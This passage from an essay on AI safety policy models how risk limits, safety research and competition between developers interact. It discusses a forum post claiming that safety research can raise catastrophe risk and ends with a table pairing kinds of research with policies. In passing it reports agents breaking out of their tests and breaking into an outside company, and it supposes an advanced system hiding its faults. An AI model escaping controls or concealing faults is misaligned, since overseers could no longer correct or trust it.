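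| Limit on each firm's risk | k | Performance | Chance that at least one firm causes a disaster | Each firm's chance of ending up with the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 33 | 56% | 22% |
| None | 0.005 | 67 | 56% | 22% |
| 20% | 0.01 | 20 | 36% | 32% |
| 20% | 0.005 | 40 | 36% | 32% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 10 | 19% | 41% |
| 10% | 0.005 | 20 | 19% | 41% |

If researchers halve k and the limit stays at 20 percent, the firms double their performance and the public is no safer. The research makes the public safer only if the regulator also lowers the limit. At a limit of 10 percent, each firm's risk is halved and performance stays at 20, where it was before the breakthrough. Without the breakthrough, the stricter limit would have cut performance to 10, and customers would probably have objected.

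A regulator could instead limit performance directly. With a limit of 20, halving k would reduce each firm's risk from 20 to 10 percent without any change in the law. But firms would have less reason to do the research. If one firm alone halves its k under the 20 percent risk limit, it can double its performance, and its chance of ending up with the prize rises from 32 to 43 percent. Under the performance limit, its chance rises only to 36 percent. As a compromise, the regulator could lower the risk limit from 20 to 15 percent when k falls by half, which would still allow performance to rise to 30.

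A risk limit also depends on accurate tests. If the official test detects only half of the danger, a firm can report a risk of 20 percent when the true figure is 40. A firm that knew the true risk would choose to stop at 33 percent, as it would with no rule. Shlegeris expects this kind of failure, and it is a strong reason to fund better tests before a law relies on them. Nobody can yet measure k for a real AI system. The 20 percent limit is only an illustration, and few people would knowingly accept a risk that high.

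### Could safety research increase the danger?

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a 2026 forum post, argues that safety research can backfire when governments don't require developers to use it. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) The argument has four premises:

1. Developers with more capable AI improve it faster.
2. Cautious developers, who follow higher safety standards, advance more slowly than reckless ones.
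3. Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong policy work, cautious developers will adopt more of the safeguards that researchers recommend than reckless ones will.

If all four hold, each new safeguard slows only the cautious developers. Investors then move their money to the faster companies, whose AI also helps build its successors, so the gap widens. With less safety research, the cautious companies would be slowed less and might regain the lead through a lucky breakthrough. The best outcome in the post combines strong research with strong policy, so that every developer must meet the same standards. Its author wants more money for lobbying and policy work, preferably without cutting research.

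The author calls the claim that caution slows a developer down "perhaps the weakest" of the four, but still believes it. Safety checks use computing power, and a failed check can mean retraining a model. Cautious companies may also turn down profitable contracts. The post's example is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, after which the government designated the company a supply chain risk and federal contractors could not use its products.

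Anthropic's success is the obvious counterexample to this argument. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, leaves the argument off his main list because it "feels somewhat falsified" now that Anthropic has taken the lead. According to *Have we already lost?*, many people doubted in 2024 that Anthropic could keep up, partly because it had much less computing power than its rivals. However, Anthropic might have been further ahead without its safety work. It also dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did, so its success doesn't show that a company could have kept that promise and still led.

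The post acknowledges that reckless developers can lose time too. OpenAI paused some of its training and shelved a model after its agents broke out of their tests. But the post argues that a more advanced system might hide its faults until it was too late to correct them, in which case the reckless developer would not have a useful early setback.

The argument also wrongly assumes that safety research always adds to a developer's burden. Research that reveals a new danger often does, because a cautious company then feels obliged to add another safeguard, but research that makes an existing safeguard cheaper reduces the burden. When Anthropic made its weapons classifiers much cheaper to run, a cautious company could keep up more easily, and a less cautious one had less reason to refuse such classifiers.

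Even if a cautious developer falls behind, the total danger may not rise. Suppose one firm in the two-firm race voluntarily limits its risk to 20 percent, while k is 0.01 and its rival sets no such limit. The rival faces a slower competitor, so it slows down too, and its risk falls from 33 to 29 percent. The cautious firm now wins only 41 percent of the time, but the chance of at least one disaster falls from 56 to 43 percent. Gan's three-company model also becomes safer when one company slows down alone.

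This example covers only one race, but the post's argument is about leads that grow over time. If a reckless company pulled so far ahead that it had no serious competitors, its own attitude to risk would matter more than pressure from the firms behind it. The main dispute is whether AI that helps to build AI will produce such a lead. Anyone who expects that it will has more reason to worry about safeguards that only careful companies adopt.

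Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reach a similar conclusion without relying on competition. They assume that AI systems will eventually fail, that more powerful systems do more harm when they fail, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful before that happens. Under these assumptions, safety work does more harm than good on average. They consider three kinds of reply, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism, and find problems with each. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that failure is inevitable, so a reader who thinks good research could prevent failure need not accept the conclusion. A limit on how powerful systems may become would also weaken the argument, because developers could then use safety measures without building something more dangerous.

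Policy work can also backfire. Schmied points out that bad regulation can, for example, concentrate power or increase the risk of conflict between major countries. He adds that research can do harm by giving false reassurance or speeding up AI development. He thinks there is perhaps a 60 percent chance that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far, and says he could easily change his mind. More spending on research or policy is therefore not automatically an improvement, which is a reason to decide which policy a piece of research needs before funding it.

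### Matching research to policy

The right policy depends on what the research changes and on what still stops a developer from using it.

| Progress in research | Policy it needs | AI example | Main way the pairing fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance-enhancing safety | A risk limit that tightens as the technology improves | Training agents to stay within users' instructions | Regulators leave the limit unchanged, and developers build more powerful systems |
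| Cost reduction for a measure that pays if rivals follow | A mandate, or an agreement that covers all close competitors | Cheaper filters against requests for help with weapons | Customers move to a developer outside the rule |
| Cost reduction for a measure that does not pay the developer | Liability, a mandate, or a subsidy for the remaining cost | Expensive checks on the most dangerous tasks | The possible harm is larger than the developer could pay for, or it does the minimum |
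| Effectiveness gain | A required result, with tests that change regularly | Better protection against prompt injection | Developers prepare for the test and neglect other attacks |
| Better tests and verification | Independent auditors with a legal right of access | Testing whether agents can escape their controls | Developers choose the auditors or decide what they see |
| Progress on problems that companies neglect | Public funding, followed by a duty to use the results | Preventing harm from many interacting AI systems | Companies relabel other work to get the money, or nobody adopts the results |
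| Evidence of a new danger | A power to delay releases or slow development at every company | Agents breaking into an outside company during a test | Only the cautious developers slow down |
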